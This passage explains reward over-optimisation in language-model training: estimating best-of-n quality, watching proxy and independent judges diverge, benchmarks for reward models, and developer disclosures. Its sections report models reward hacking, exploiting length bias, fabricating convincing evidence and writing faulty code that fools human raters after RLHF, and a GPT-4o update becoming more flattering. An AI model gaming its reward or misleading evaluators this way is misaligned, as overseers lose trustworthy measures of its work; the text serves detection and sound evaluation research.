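The pool method described earlier comes from an appendix to OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021). A developer sorts the N answers to a prompt by proxy score, measures the true quality of each, and averages the measurements with weight C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n) on the answer in position i. Averaging the results over many prompts gives the curve. The estimate is unbiased because each group of n answers from the pool is a fair random draw.

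Suppose a pool has four answers whose true quality, from the lowest proxy score to the highest, is 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4.

| n | Weights, lowest to highest proxy score | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.583 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.400 |

Quality peaks at two samples here, although the proxy score of the selected answer rises all the way.

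The top-ranked answer has a weight of n/N, so estimates near the end of the curve, where n approaches N, depend on very few answers. In a large pool, an estimate for n = N/2 is about as noisy as an average of three answers per prompt, and one for n = N/10 is about as noisy as an average of 19. The pool should therefore be several times larger than the largest n. The uneven weights also reduce the number of answers an expert needs to mark. With a pool of 1,000 and n = 100, the top 44 answers carry 99% of the weight, so the expert could mark only those.

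OpenAI trained a second reward model on a separate part of the preference data to serve as the independent measure. Its scores predicted human preference well up to 64 samples, but OpenAI expected them to be too high for large enough n. The second model shares some mistakes with the first, so selecting answers by the first model's score favours some that the second also overrates.

### Reading the two curves

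Yang and colleagues had both the training judge and a stronger judge score answers every 20 training steps. They watched for the two scores to diverge and ignored the size of the gap, because a constant gap may only mean that one judge is more lenient. A fixed bias in either judge cannot make one score rise while the other falls. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token, which was affordable for periodic checks but not for scoring every answer in training.

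A bias that changes as the model changes could still produce divergence. If the stronger judge penalises a style that the model is adopting, its scores may fall even though the answers are no worse. Yang and colleagues could not rule this out from the curves alone. They also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly credited and how the answers had changed, and found signs of template-like shortcuts in both.

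A widening gap between the proxy score and the independent measure is a warning because it shows that the proxy overstates progress, but it is not always a reason to stop. With the noisy scorer from the earlier example, the gap grows from 1.78 points at 100 samples to 2.29 at 1,000, and quality is still rising. It is time to stop when the independent measure levels off or falls.

The best n also differs between prompts, so average accuracy can hide losses on some of them. Suppose that extra samples raise accuracy from 60% to 75% on four-fifths of prompts and lower it from 60% to 20% on the rest. Average accuracy still rises, to 64%. Plotting accuracy against n separately for different kinds of prompt would show the losses.

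*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) found a similar problem in a check for length bias. Across all prompts in the AlpacaEval chat benchmark, a correction to the reward scores cut the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But for three of the four reward models, the correlation among answers to the same prompt became stronger, with shorter answers now scoring higher. The pooled figure was the wrong one to monitor because best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt.

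Measured quality is noisy, so the n that scores highest will tend to look better than it is. The peak is often flat, so a developer can take the smallest n that scores about as well and confirm it on new prompts. HedgeTune automates the search for the peak. Aouad and colleagues' rule that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons suggests how far to move after collecting more data.

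### Testing a reward model in advance

Developers usually compare reward models by counting how often each one gives the better answer the higher score on a benchmark of answer pairs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang et al., 2025) found that this accuracy can be a poor guide to the results of optimisation.

They studied 14 reward models on the MATH-500 problems, running best-of-n with up to 1,024 answers per problem. For each reward model, they fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to both the proxy score and true quality, and calculated

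γ = area between the two curves / area under the true-quality curve

A γ of zero means the proxy tracks true quality exactly. Reward models with a lower γ gave better results in best-of-64 and in reinforcement learning. But measuring γ requires more than 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a small benchmark that would predict it.

The table shows how well six designs did so, using accuracy on the final answer as the measure of true quality. The last two columns give r², where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, for answers written by a Mistral model and by Llama 3 8B.

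| Right answers | Wrong answers | r², Mistral | r², Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
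| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

RewardBench, a popular benchmark, uses the design in the first row for mathematics. People tend to leave out steps, and their solutions averaged 219 tokens, compared with 407 for machine-written ones. A reward model can therefore tell the right answers from the wrong ones by style, without checking any mathematics.

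The best designs also compared several answers, and a reward model passed only if it scored every right answer above every wrong one. This is closer to what best-of-n requires, since a single overrated wrong answer can be chosen over all the others. Restyling one wrong answer into three versions added little, because all three contained the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues warn against tuning a benchmark to predict γ as closely as possible. One design with an r² close to 0.9 for γ had an r² of only 0.74 for the results of reinforcement learning, while another design reached more than 0.83 for those results. They measured γ with best-of-n, which depends on ranking the top answers correctly, whereas reinforcement learning also needs a steady signal from ordinary answers. But the reinforcement-learning results cover only nine or ten reward models per language model, so this difference could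 be due to chance.

In a smaller test on programming, a benchmark design with three right and three wrong answers predicted best-of-16 results better than two existing benchmarks did. On safety prompts, the same design ranked reward models moderately well, but r² was not significant.

Tasks with known answers allow a simpler test. MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model *MiniMax-M1* (2025), had its judge choose the best of N answers and compared the accuracy of those choices with pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of the N answers is right. Pass@N is the highest accuracy any selection rule could achieve, so the difference measures the accuracy lost to the judge's mistakes.

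### Human raters can be misled too

Optimisation can exploit people's mistakes as well as a reward model's, so human ratings can fail as a final check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared human ratings with known correct answers before and after reinforcement learning, using two small models from 2023, Llama 2 7B and Deepseek-Coder 7B.

In the reading task, the Llama model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. The researchers trained the reading model against a general reward model, built from public chatbot comparisons, or a task-specific one. They rewarded the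 programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because the students also tended to write simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
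| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings, so a developer who relied on approval would have seen progress where there was almost none. After training, the reading model fabricated more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model's faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the original model's, so carelessness does not explain the result.

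Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how far this applies to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), they report that the original code cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the reading questions became unanswerable. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding plausible, and the language model could not learn to answer correctly.

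They repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. Accuracy then rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but again truncated the passages and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The original decline therefore also depended on Llama 2 or on another detail of the set-up.

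According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the missing information as realistic, because human evaluators often cannot check everything. Chandna's team did not repeat the human study, the task-specific reading experiment or the programming experiment, but they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

The critique casts doubt on whether standard training usually misleads raters this much. But the original raters did accept more wrong answers after the models they saw were trained, and even before that training they were wrong about 40% of the time on a question with two options. Short, unaided ratings are therefore a weak final measure for hard tasks. A developer can test the raters by mixing in answers whose correctness is known and tracking how many wrong ones they accept at each checkpoint. Zhou's hidden anchor tested an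 LLM judge in a similar way.

### What developers have disclosed

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a Chinese reasoning model, reports setting a limit in advance on training with preference-based rewards. The last stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps and used these rewards only in the final 400, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. The paper shows a run in which the helpfulness reward rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. Those problems give a useful warning because their marking does not depend on the reward model. But the 400-step limit suits one reward model and one set of training settings, so other developers would have to find their own limit.

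*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, also trains against a learned reward last, to give the model less time to exploit it. Its developers checked the reward-model score on prompts from a separate chat benchmark every five steps, and released the model from iteration 29. Because the check used the same reward model as training, it could reveal overfitting but not over-optimisation.

MiniMax found that offline tests and precautions often failed to keep its judge's preference for long answers from affecting training, so its developers monitored length during training. If answers grew longer and earned more reward without any gain in task success or depth of reasoning, the developers immediately recalibrated the judge rather than stopping. This method only works for a bias the developers already know to look for.

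Researchers have also tried to automate the decision. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a rule that stops a run based on scores from separate evaluations. In simulations, 98% of the runs it flagged were reward hacking, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of healthy runs. Stopping at a fixed point flagged far too many healthy runs, and waiting for the training loss to level off missed many more bad ones. Nobody has yet tested the rule on records of real training. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping when a detector signalled reward hacking worked better than a KL penalty for Llama 2 7B, although GPT-4 judged the results.

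Testing changes separately can also miss a problem that appears only when they are combined. OpenAI's early assessment, quoted by Willison (2025), was that each change in a GPT-4o update had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model more flattering. According to *OpenAI's Latest Tech Report*, a third-party summary, OpenAI then said it would block releases over testers' qualitative concerns even when the measurements looked good.
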